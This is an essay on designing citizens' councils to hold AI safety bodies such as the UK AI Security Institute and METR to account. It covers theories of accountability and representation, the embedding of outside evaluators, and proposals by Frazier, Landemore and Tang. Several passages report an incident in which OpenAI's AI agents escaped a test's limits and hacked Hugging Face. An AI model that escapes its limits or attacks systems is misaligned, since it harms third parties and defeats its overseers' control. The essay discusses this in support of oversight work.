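# Citizens' councils to oversee AI safety bodies: design, representation and accountability

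## What AI safety bodies are and what holding one to account requires

An AI safety body is an organisation that tests AI systems for danger, sets safety rules for them or decides whether they are safe enough. Some are public, some are private and a few are international. Their judgements affect people who had no part in choosing them. One proposed remedy is an oversight council, a standing group of outsiders whose job is to hold the body to account. It could be a citizens' council, whose members represent the people of one country or region, or a human council, whose members represent humanity as a whole. As of December 2026, no council of either kind appears to have power over an AI safety body, so anyone designing such a council has to borrow from institutions in other fields.

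An oversight council monitors the organisation that judges an AI system, and its members may never use the system themselves. "Oversight" in AI also commonly means a person's supervision of what a system does, such as a radiologist checking an AI's reading of a scan or an engineer who can halt an AI agent in the middle of a task, but that is not the council's role.

### Who controls the existing bodies

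The UK's AI Security Institute is a government team that tests the most capable AI models. Ministers control it. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced its change of name from the AI Safety Institute in Munich on 14 February 2025, and wrote to tell the responsible committee of MPs ten days later (Kyle, 2025). In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the institute's parent department (The Straits Times, *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*). That September Burnham, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan and the Cabinet Office jointly announced a new vice-chair for the institute (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The government can remove the leaders it appoints because the institute has no statute of its own to protect them.

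Parliament can ask questions, mostly through select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs that examine the work of departments. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs one such committee, sent Narayan questions about the incident in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She gave Narayan two weeks to reply and said the answer would be public. On 13 October the institute itself appeared before a different committee, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). MPs can embarrass a minister in this way, but they cannot dismiss the institute's director.

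The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has had trouble keeping a director. Chris Fall resigned three months after taking the post, Capacity reported in *Global AI leadership shakeup*.

Independent evaluators answer to fewer people still. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Its board includes a former executive director, according to METR's page *Emma Abele*. Donations pay for most of its work, and one of its funders is the UK institute, itself an AI safety body. METR states that it has taken no money from AI companies, though it makes considerable use of free access to their models. Nobody outside METR can appoint or dismiss its leaders, but legislators can hear from them. Its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written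 testimony on the Hugging Face incident, and METR published the testimony on 30 September 2026. AI companies probably have more leverage over METR than any other outsiders, since they can withdraw its access.

Companies have their own safety bodies. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release, is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. That board picks the committee's members and can replace them. State attorneys general, who supervise charities, can question the foundation, but the public has no such right. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a different design, in which trustees choose members of the company's board. The weakness of OpenAI's arrangement showed in early 2026, when critics accused the company of failing to follow its own safety framework. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous,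 but two outside analysts concluded that it was not. The dispute was left unresolved because no independent body existed to settle it, as Model Republic noted in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

Few AI safety bodies are international. The European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, is part of the European Commission, which appoints the office's head and can remove them. The European Parliament can question commissioners, but it can dismiss the Commission only as a whole, by a two-thirds vote. The nearest global equivalent is the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly appoints its members, and the panel assesses evidence but does not test models itself.

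### What counts as accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives a widely used definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. These can be informal, such as bad publicity, and need not follow every time, but the actor has to know that they could. Bovens argues that openness helps accountability but does not amount to it, because publishing a document does not create a forum to examine it.

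METR's recent work at Anthropic is a good test of the definition, since it is about as open as this kind of work gets. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. According to the study, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say that material had been redacted. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

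METR asked questions and reached a judgement in public, but neither METR nor its readers could require Anthropic to act on it. Readers also could not see enough of the evidence to check METR's interpretation. If METR is treated as the actor being held to account, even less of Bovens's definition is met. METR explained itself voluntarily, to no particular audience, and no forum had the authority to require METR to revise its work.

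Consulting the public falls short for a related reason, which is clearest in the citizens' assembly. Most designs for a citizens' council start from this institution. Organisers send out invitations, usually at random, then draw members by lottery from the people who volunteer. They set limits for groups such as graduates or people under 30 so that the assembly resembles the population. Choosing people for a public role by lottery is called sortition. The members hear evidence, question experts, deliberate in small groups with trained moderators and agree on recommendations. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, describes the French Citizens' Convention on Climate, which began in 2019. Its 150 members matched the French population on six traits, including age and education. They met for seven sessions over several months, received pay and compensation for lost income, and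 produced 149 proposals for cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

The French president had promised to pass these proposals on "without a filter". The government's 2021 climate law weakened several of the main ones, and most never took effect in their original form. The members met once more that year and rated the government's response poorly. They could question and judge the government, as an accountability forum does, but they could not impose consequences. A citizens' council could use the assembly's methods for choosing and informing members, but it would also need to be permanent and have some power over the body it oversees.

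### The September 2026 pledges, and who checks the evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could verify the company's safety practices and report incidents (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The promise goes some way towards supplying a forum. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would have a desk, a badge and a company laptop, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control; the company could redact sensitive material but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable, as Infobae reported in *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge within hours. By contrast, METR did its first work on GPT-4 and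 Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it had found, and in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* it declined to call that work meaningful oversight.

Carrying out the pledges has been less straightforward. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports. Ten days later, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can dispute redactions in public,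 Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need its approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of what Altman had promised. Apollo Research, one of the four, has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo is not allowed to publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it some other way.

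This leaves open who checks the evaluators, and the obvious worry is their financial ties to the companies they evaluate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists tests of independence, including that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and that it acknowledged when announcing the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing this sort of tie.

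METR's case is more instructive because it takes no fees, so money is not the problem. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. According to Reuters, they stood by their findings but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Even METR, which may be the most independent evaluator in the field, faces this pressure. Better funding would not remove it, but a legal right of entry might. Amodei (2026) has since proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators be made part of frontier AI legislation.

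Evaluators rely heavily on their own judgement, which a right of entry would still leave unexamined. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. (Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.) Accountants can check a company's books against a rule, but AI evaluators mostly have no such rule, and two competent teams could disagree about the same evidence. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) adds that evaluators cannot reassure a rival lab or a rival government if the labs engage them and set the thresholds they judge by. It calls for a global citizens' assembly to act as witness.

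### Whether legislatures could do the job

Democracies already control experts through ministers who direct them, legislatures that question the ministers, and courts that enforce the law. A new council is worth creating only if these controls leave a gap.

Ministers have conflicting roles. Narayan answers to Parliament for the UK institute but is also responsible for the growth of British AI. Narayan's written answer to Parliament in March 2026, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described the institute as working both to understand the risks of frontier AI and to ensure that the technology "delivers on its potential for UK growth". Courts need a law to apply and somebody to bring a case, and a British judge would have little to enforce. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that MPs found the UK has no definition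 of unacceptable harm from AI, no risk thresholds and no statutory power to gain access to models.

Critics say that legislatures know too little and have lost the public's trust. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) makes this case for the United States and suggests a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that would move from gathering public input towards oversight. However, in one survey the paper cites, Americans trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or industry to deal with AI guardrails, which supports an expert body such as METR more than a council of lay people.

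*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) gives a more fundamental reason to want more than expert bodies. Safe performance does not establish anyone's right to set the rules, and people accept authority when they recognise where it comes from, can follow its reasons and can challenge it. But Abiri's first recommendation is to make the rules in venues that a political community already treats as authoritative. A new council would lack the recognition that a parliament already has, and would have to earn it.

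The most practical objection is that a legislature with better staff could fill the gap by itself. The US Congress had such a staff in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it stopped funding in 1995. Recent British experience suggests how much a committee can do even without one. At a single sitting in October 2026, MPs heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of four AI companies, then the institute and senior officials. They later recommended a statutory regulator, separate from the institute, with powers to pause risky training and block deployment, and said that ministers answerable to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts. In November the institute warned Burnham by letter that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. The government published the letter, and Burnham spoke about AI's dangers before a committee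 of senior MPs, as UA.News reported in *British PM to create AI committee*. Unlike a council chosen by lottery, Parliament can also change the law, and voters can remove its members.

The objection is strong for a government institute in a working democracy, where a citizens' council would have to show what it adds to a well-staffed committee. It might add some independence from party politics, since giving the committee more analysts would not weaken a governing party's influence over its own MPs. The objection is weaker for private evaluators, because legislators have little power over them until they pass a law. It also does not apply across borders, because people in most of the world live with whatever risks American models bring, while their own parliaments have no say over METR, the Commerce Department or the institute in London.

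## Choosing what the council decides

The members and powers that an oversight council needs depend on its job. Xiyue's *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates four tasks a citizens' assembly might take on: stating values and acceptable levels of risk, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing an emergency response, and reviewing afterwards whether an institution acted legitimately. Xiyue would have assemblies state values and acceptable levels of risk and carry out the later review, but not diagnose incidents. Officials would choose emergency responses within limits that an assembly had helped to set.

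### Four possible tasks

Xiyue thinks an assembly is suited to deciding how much risk to accept for AI's benefits, because this is a judgement about what matters to people that expertise in machine learning does not settle, and it can usually wait for months of discussion. Rose similarly argues that the public should define values and priorities, and experts should work out how to put them into practice.

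Xiyue's example, the French climate convention, is a weaker precedent than it looks because the government had already fixed the emissions target, and the members worked out how to reach it fairly. A council that decided how much AI risk is acceptable would be setting the target itself, and would have to state it in terms that a safety body could apply. The UK's institute could not test whether a model meets the standard "AI should be safe". "No company may release a model that gives an untrained person serious help in making a pathogen" is better, though somebody still has to decide what counts as serious help. The dispute over OpenAI's safety framework was about wording of this kind. The members would probably have to work in rounds, stating a limit, seeing how the safety body proposes to measure it, and saying whether that is what they meant.

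Values are also hard to separate from facts. How much caution people want depends on how likely they think a disaster is, and experts disagree about that. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. President Trump has dismissed such warnings as exaggerated. A council could avoid taking sides by saying which precautions it wants if the chance is one in ten and which it wants if the chance is one in ten thousand.

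An opinion poll would be cheaper, but its results would be less specific. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. That is a clear preference for caution, but a safety body can't tell from it how much delay people would accept, or which risks they would accept it to avoid.

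I would expect the harder problem to be acceptance.

A hundred people can change their minds over several weekends of evidence while the millions they represent hear none of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for focusing too much on sortition and deliberation, and argues for more attention to enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. In a working democracy, a citizens' council would therefore do better to propose limits for parliament to adopt than to impose its own. A council representing all of humanity would have no world parliament to propose them to.

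Xiyue argues that assemblies should be kept out of technical diagnosis because it has to be fast, it needs specialised knowledge, and the details may be dangerous to share. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports the point about speed. Common Dreams reports that the attack went unnoticed for days until Hugging Face raised the alarm. A lay council could have contributed nothing at that stage.

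The argument that members know too little is weaker. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide whether Harvard could build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from one species into another. It set up a review board whose members included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board let the research go ahead under safeguards, according to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026). The safeguards closely resembled what scientists had recommended at a conference the year before, so it is hard to tell how much the members' judgement added. The members were also setting terms for the research, which is closer to judging acceptable risk than to finding the cause of an accident. Still, the case suggests that time and secrecy are better reasons than lack of knowledge for leaving diagnosis to experts.

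Whoever explains an incident to the council shapes what the council later says about it, so the council would need a way to get a second opinion from a team that the safety body did not choose.

Emergencies call for both speed and public authority. Xiyue proposes that an assembly help agree the limits of emergency action beforehand, so that officials can act quickly within them. Members might decide, for instance, who may order a company to shut down a model and how soon the order lapses. Rules about powers would probably stay useful longer than a list of foreseen emergencies, since the next emergency may not be on the list. Such rules would not have helped Hugging Face until somebody noticed the attack.

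Of the council's possible tasks, reviewing conduct afterwards comes closest to accountability as Bovens defines it. Members compare what an institution did with broadly shared norms, and they can take their time. METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face incident would make a good test case. Lay people are well placed to judge whether evaluators should let the fear of deterring developers affect a report, as it affected this one. Judging whether a particular redaction hid something important is much harder, and they would need expert help.

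The review could be unfair in two ways. If the council has never stated its limits, the safety body learns the standard only when the council gives its verdict. If the council has stated them, its members may blame the safety body for a failure caused by their own badly drawn limit. Fixed terms for council members would reduce the second danger, because new members would apply limits that their predecessors chose.

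### Frazier's People's AI Constitution Council

Some AI companies train their models to follow a "constitution", a document that sets out the values and rules a model should act on. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes that ordinary Americans choose among such documents. A lottery would pick 100 people to represent the country for two-year terms. Before starting, they would spend three months learning about AI from materials compiled by government and industry experts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American AI safety body, would probably play the central role in preparing them.

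The members would then select three constitutions, without drafting any. AI companies, nonprofits and university programmes could submit candidates, and so could members of the public who gathered at least 100,000 signatures. CAISI would check the submissions for missing components and undue risks, and evaluate how models trained on each constitution perform. The three selected constitutions would remain in effect for two years. If new capabilities made one inadequate, CAISI could call the council back and suggest amendments. The next council could keep, amend or replace all three.

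A company could train its models on any constitution, but it would have to use one of the council's three to win federal contracts that carried the requirement. Frazier expects few companies to give up these lucrative contracts, and thinks private customers would come to prefer models that meet the same standard.

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) gives some reason for doubt. In Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball, a former White House adviser, describes a contract that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. In autumn 2025 an undersecretary decided the restrictions were too onerous. Anthropic gave way on some points but not on those two. The department dropped the company as a contractor and labelled Claude a supply chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for firms controlled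 by foreign states.

At least one company has lost a federal contract rather than change its limits. A bigger problem for Frazier's proposal is that the government wanted those limits loosened. An agency would be reluctant to buy only models whose citizen-chosen constitution rules out things it wants to do, so the proposal would probably need a statute that binds agencies as well as companies.

### Landemore's global consultation

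Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford who helps design citizens' assemblies, would start by consulting the whole world. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a consultation in three tiers, in which each slower tier corrects the faster one before it.

In the first tier, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have around a billion monthly users, so no government could reach as many people as quickly. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a short draft constitution that shows regional differences. In the second tier, people would discuss and correct the draft online, with AI systems moderating. In the third, countries and regions would hold citizens' assemblies, and referendums where possible. Their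 results would go to a global citizens' assembly, ideally under the United Nations. This assembly could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

No court could enforce this constitution. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many signatories violate but which campaigners and governments have cited for decades. States and companies that refused to take part would lose standing, and perhaps access to joint safety research or chip-sharing arrangements. That threat would be strongest against countries that depend on others for their chips and weakest against the United States, the country it would be most important to influence.

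Landemore concedes that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that AI models add their own biases to the summary. Her defence is that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations built on them and corrected the exclusion. But American women waited more than 130 years for a constitutional right to vote, and the reason for starting with chatbots is that there may be very little time. The defence works only if the slower tiers follow, and AI companies might lose interest in paying for those once they had a draft they found acceptable.

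### An assembly on the pace of frontier AI

The idea of a global assembly on AI predates the current argument about slowing AI development. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way*, made an early case for governing AI through sortition, and Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, suggested that a global assembly could reduce the rivalry between states. In September 2026 Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, proposed an assembly that would help to set the pace of frontier AI. It would represent humanity's diversity, stay independent of both AI companies and national governments, and draw its influence from its credibility.

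Landemore and Tang see a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. The fear that China will win is the main argument against binding rules at home, so ending the race between the countries would remove the best excuse for the race among companies. They think these races are closer to a "stag hunt" than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people treat them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, named after a story of Rousseau's, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag and goes after the hare only from fear that another hunter will. Here the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

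In an invented example, two rivals each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 4, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player who thinks the other will slow down with probability *p* can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so slowing down is better when *p* is above two-thirds. Raising each side's confidence that the other will slow down from a half to four-fifths would therefore change both decisions, without any change in the payoffs. Larger groups are harder to reassure, because a single defector is enough to make cooperation fail. If five rivals act independently and a company is 90 percent sure that each will slow down, it should put the chance that all five do at only 59 percent.

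Landemore and Tang say that this kind of assurance needs verification and a witness all parties find credible. Outside evaluators could do the verification, but rivals may distrust evaluators the companies hired, so the assembly would be the witness.

The argument fails if one side would rather win than share a slowdown. If the 3 in the example were a 5, racing would be the better choice however much the rivals trusted each other. The early reactions to Amodei's call to pace the frontier suggest that Washington may prefer to win. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed the warnings and that the White House adviser David Sacks said companies were free to slow down on their own. Austin writes that Trump had also threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down, and a Federal Trade Commission official said that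 America needed to win the race "absolutely". China's preference is less clear. Its foreign ministry warned against "vicious competition", but it was partly answering Amodei's call for continued limits on China's access to advanced chips.

The companies look more like Rousseau's hunters. Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to back an international slowdown. A trusted witness might therefore help with the race between companies. In the race between governments, at least one government would first have to change its mind about how much winning is worth. An assembly might help persuade it, but that is a different job from witnessing.

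Setting the pace would also involve choosing different speeds for different systems. Two days before the essay appeared, Tang told a Japanese television programme that safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating, while computing power meant for poorly understood systems should go to safer areas instead (SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026)). Somebody would have to sort systems into those groups, and much of that work is technical.

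### Overseeing a safety body instead

All three proposals aim to steer companies, models or the pace of development. A council that oversees an AI safety body has a narrower subject. Its members would ask whether the body tested for the right dangers, applied the limits it was supposed to, and told the public what it found.

Frazier's design would have to change considerably for a council to oversee a safety body. Under the design, CAISI would help to brief the members, screen the options and decide when to call them back between terms. That may be reasonable when the members are judging constitutions, but if they were judging CAISI, someone else would have to do all three jobs so that CAISI was not preparing the evidence about itself. The council also could not use federal contracts as leverage, because CAISI does not compete for them. The council's leverage would have to come from something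 the safety body needs, such as its legal mandate or its budget. Designers would also have to choose how much of the decision to hand over to the council, and *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) offers a scale for describing this.

Landemore's consultation could set the standards for a review but could not carry one out, because a safety body makes new decisions every month and somebody has to follow them up. The threat of a damaged reputation might influence a safety body more than it does a state, because an evaluator like METR has little to offer if people stop believing its reports, while a government that ignores a global declaration still has its army and economy.

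Landemore and Tang's assembly would need the least change. Its members could not inspect a company themselves and would rely on the evaluators' findings, so a rival government would have to trust both the evaluators and the assembly. If the members also examined the evaluators' independence and methods, and said publicly whether the evaluators' reports were credible, the assembly would already do much of a human council's work.

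Some older proposals come close to this role. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested that a worldwide citizens' assembly replace OpenAI's appointed board or sit alongside it, according to Democracy Without Borders. An assembly that replaced the board would be running the organisation, though, and would need its own overseer. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes another option, "deliberative review", in which regional panels and public delegates give their views on scientific reports or global summits. That could suit the UN's scientific panel on AI, provided the delegates could later ask what the panel had done with their comments.

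A citizens' council might soon be useful at the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up. The companies will fund the authority, which will coordinate incident reporting and the testing of models before release. They say they modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin points out that the financial body works only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, backs it, and that the AI body has no equivalent. A citizens' council could not replace such an agency, which has investigators and legal powers, but it could say which incidents the public expects to hear about and check each year whether the authority had disclosed them.

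### Whether a council would be too slow

Decisions about AI now happen in weeks. Seventeen days after Amodei called for pacing the frontier, the heads of the leading AI companies were in Washington to sign a voluntary agreement on regulating themselves. An assembly that started on the day of Amodei's essay and followed the French convention's timetable would still have been hearing its first witnesses. Landemore largely accepts the objection that assemblies are too slow. She would prefer in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible if there were a few years to spare, but she puts the online consultation first because nothing else is fast enough.

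A permanent council would avoid some of the delay because its members would already be chosen and know the basics. Legislatures are also slow. In June 2026 Frazier noted that Congress had yet to pass any law in response to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. But even a permanent council could not deliberate properly about each new model before its release.

Xiyue's division of tasks is a better reply because it keeps the council out of urgent decisions. The members set limits in advance, the safety body applies them as quickly as events require, and the members later review what it did. This depends on the limits remaining useful after the current models are replaced. Frazier advises legislators to regulate outcomes instead of technical features such as parameter count, and the same advice would suit a council. For example, a limit on help with making pathogens remains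 relevant to the next generation of models, while a limit on model size may not.

If a safety body wrongly clears a model that then causes a catastrophe, a later review by the council cannot undo the harm. Reviewing routine approvals and near misses would catch some bad habits earlier. For the gravest risks, the council could also set a default rule. If a model raises a danger that no existing limit covers, a safety body with the power to block its release must do so until the council's members have met. The company waiting to release the model would then bear the burden of slow deliberation. Companies would resist this rule, as would any government that believes it is in a race to develop AI.

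## Choosing between lottery, election and appointment

A council that sets limits on AI risk in the public's name and later judges whether a safety body kept to them needs members with some claim to speak for the public. Organisers can draw the members by lottery, voters can elect them, or an authority such as a minister or a parliament can appoint them. The choice affects how far members can fairly claim to speak for the public and whom they will try to please.

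### What it means to represent someone

Most discussions of representation start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which distinguishes several meanings of the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, authorisation is the process by which a representative gets the position. Accountability here means that the people represented can punish the representative or get a response. Descriptive representation is resemblance, such as a shared background or experience. Substantive representation is what the representative does to advance people's interests.

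Suppose a nurse from Leeds sits on a British citizens' council. The nurse resembles other nurses whatever happens at the meetings, but to act for them has to do something, such as press the AI Security Institute to test whether a model could help someone shut down a hospital's computers. A lawyer who has never worked on a ward might do that better. Pitkin saw a tension between resemblance and accountability, because people can be held accountable for their actions but not for the characteristics they share with others.

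Mansbridge (2008), in *A "Selection Model" of Political Representation*, contrasts two ways to keep representatives faithful. The sanctions model assumes that representatives' interests conflict with those of the people they represent, who must therefore watch them closely and reward or punish them. In the selection model, people choose a representative who already wants what they want, then mostly leave that person alone. The representative must still explain decisions, and people keep some sanctions in reserve. Mansbridge argues that selection is more efficient when future decisions are unpredictable and representatives are hard to monitor and must act flexibly.

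Voters would find it hard to judge the members of an oversight council. Nobody knows which dangers next year's models will bring, and the members may read evidence that the public cannot see. A voter who has only the redacted version of an evaluator's report can't tell whether a member was right to accept it.

The selection model depends on finding people whose aims match the public's. In an election, voters try to identify these people themselves, whereas with appointment, someone whose own aims may differ from the public's does the choosing. A lottery involves no such search, so any one person drawn may be careless or selfish, but a large group drawn at random from the whole population will have roughly the population's mix of aims.

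### How the methods compare

Only an election lets people both choose their representatives and remove them. Appointees get their authority indirectly and usually answer to whoever appointed them. Members selected by lottery also have indirect authority, since voters or their parliament can agree to use a lottery but nobody chooses the particular people it selects. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that everyone else would have to defer to those people blindly. The advantage of a lottery is that its members resemble the people they represent. None of these methods guarantees that members will act in people's interests.

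A simple lottery gives everyone who enters an equal chance of a seat, although quotas and refusals make the chances unequal. Elections give people equal votes, but the seats tend to go to those with money, free time or a well-known name. Appointments go to people the appointer has heard of, but an appointer who wants a diverse council can choose one, even when the council is too small for a random draw to produce diversity reliably. If a tenth of the population belongs to some group, a random draw of 12 people will include no one from that group 28 percent of the time, while a draw of 100 will almost never leave it out.

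Appointment is more likely to produce competent members, since the appointer can ask for evidence of skill. How much this matters depends on the job. In ancient Athens, a council of 500 citizens, drawn by lot each year, handled technical and administrative business with expert advice, as Ter-Minassian describes. But the Athenians elected their generals, because command took a skill that most citizens lacked. An oversight council could divide its work similarly, with members drawn by lot to judge conduct and a chief investigator hired for investigative skill.

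Each method also gives members different incentives. Elected members who want another term have to pay attention to voters, but they may also avoid unpopular findings or need campaign money, which AI companies could supply. Appointees who want a second term have reason to please whoever can grant it. People chosen by lottery owe their seats to no one, but they also have no career reason to work hard, so pay and the expectations of fellow members matter more. Lobbyists can still reach them after the draw, as activists did near the venue of the French climate convention. Some members of that convention also felt that the experts were steering them.

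The lottery's supporters' strongest argument is that nobody can buy the membership in advance. A company that wanted a friendly council would have to win over the members one at a time, then start again after the next draw. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, adds that AI affects everybody but not everybody can take part in every decision, so rotation shares out the responsibility.

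Elections look better when the council is in conflict with the safety body it oversees. A director who dislikes the council's verdict will ask who chose its members, and elected members can say that voters did. Voters can also remove a council that has grown too friendly with the safety body. Elected members have a weaker claim to represent the public if few people vote, a familiar problem in elections of governors at English NHS hospitals.

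The case for appointment rests on skill and speed. A parliament could choose 12 capable people in a few weeks, including some able to notice what a technical report leaves out. Appointment is most dangerous when the government that chooses the council also runs the safety body. A British minister who appointed the institute's leaders and the members of its oversight council would control both bodies.

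A lottery seems the best starting point for a citizens' council that sets limits and publishes reviews, provided another institution with its own mandate decides whether to act on the findings. If the council itself could dismiss a director, its members' lack of authorisation would be much harder to defend.

### ICANN's worldwide election

Electing a human council would mean holding a vote across borders, as the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) did in 2000. ICANN is a private nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. It began work in 1998, when the US government was giving up direct control of those functions. The original plan reserved nine of the 19 seats on its board for ordinary internet users but did not settle how to fill them. In the October vote, users elected five directors. The *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections*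 by the Carter Center, an experienced observer of national elections, describes the vote as the first of its kind.

Anyone aged 16 or over with an email address and a postal address could take part in ICANN's election for free. Applicants registered online, received a PIN by post, and then activated their membership on the website. Each of five world regions elected one director. A committee appointed by ICANN's board put candidates on every ballot, and members could add others, up to a total of seven per ballot. Candidates put forward by members needed endorsements from 2 percent of the region's activated members, with a minimum of 20. Voters ranked the candidates. If nobody had a majority, the candidate in last place was eliminated and those votes went to the voters' next choices. Four regions produced a majority in the first round, while North America needed five rounds.

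ICANN planned for about 20,000 registrations, but about 158,000 people completed the first stage, and a late surge overwhelmed the servers and shut out an unknown number of others. Fewer than half of those who registered activated their membership, partly because letters failed to arrive, and fewer than half of the activated members voted. The membership figures below come from ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000), and the vote counts come from the Carter Center.

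| Region | Activated members | Votes | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 315 | 130 | Nii Quaynor (Ghana) |
| Asia and Pacific | 38,246 | 17,745 | Masanobu Katoh (Japan) |
| Europe | 23,442 | 11,309 | Andy Müller-Maguhn (Germany) |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3,548 | 1,402 | Ivan Moura Campos (Brazil) |
| North America | 10,632 | 3,449 | Karl Auerbach (United States) |
| Total | 76,183 | 34,035 | |

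One vote in Africa carried as much weight as 136 in Asia and the Pacific. The election's designers had accepted some inequality so that every region would be represented. They expected a later global vote for the other four seats to balance it, but that vote never took place.

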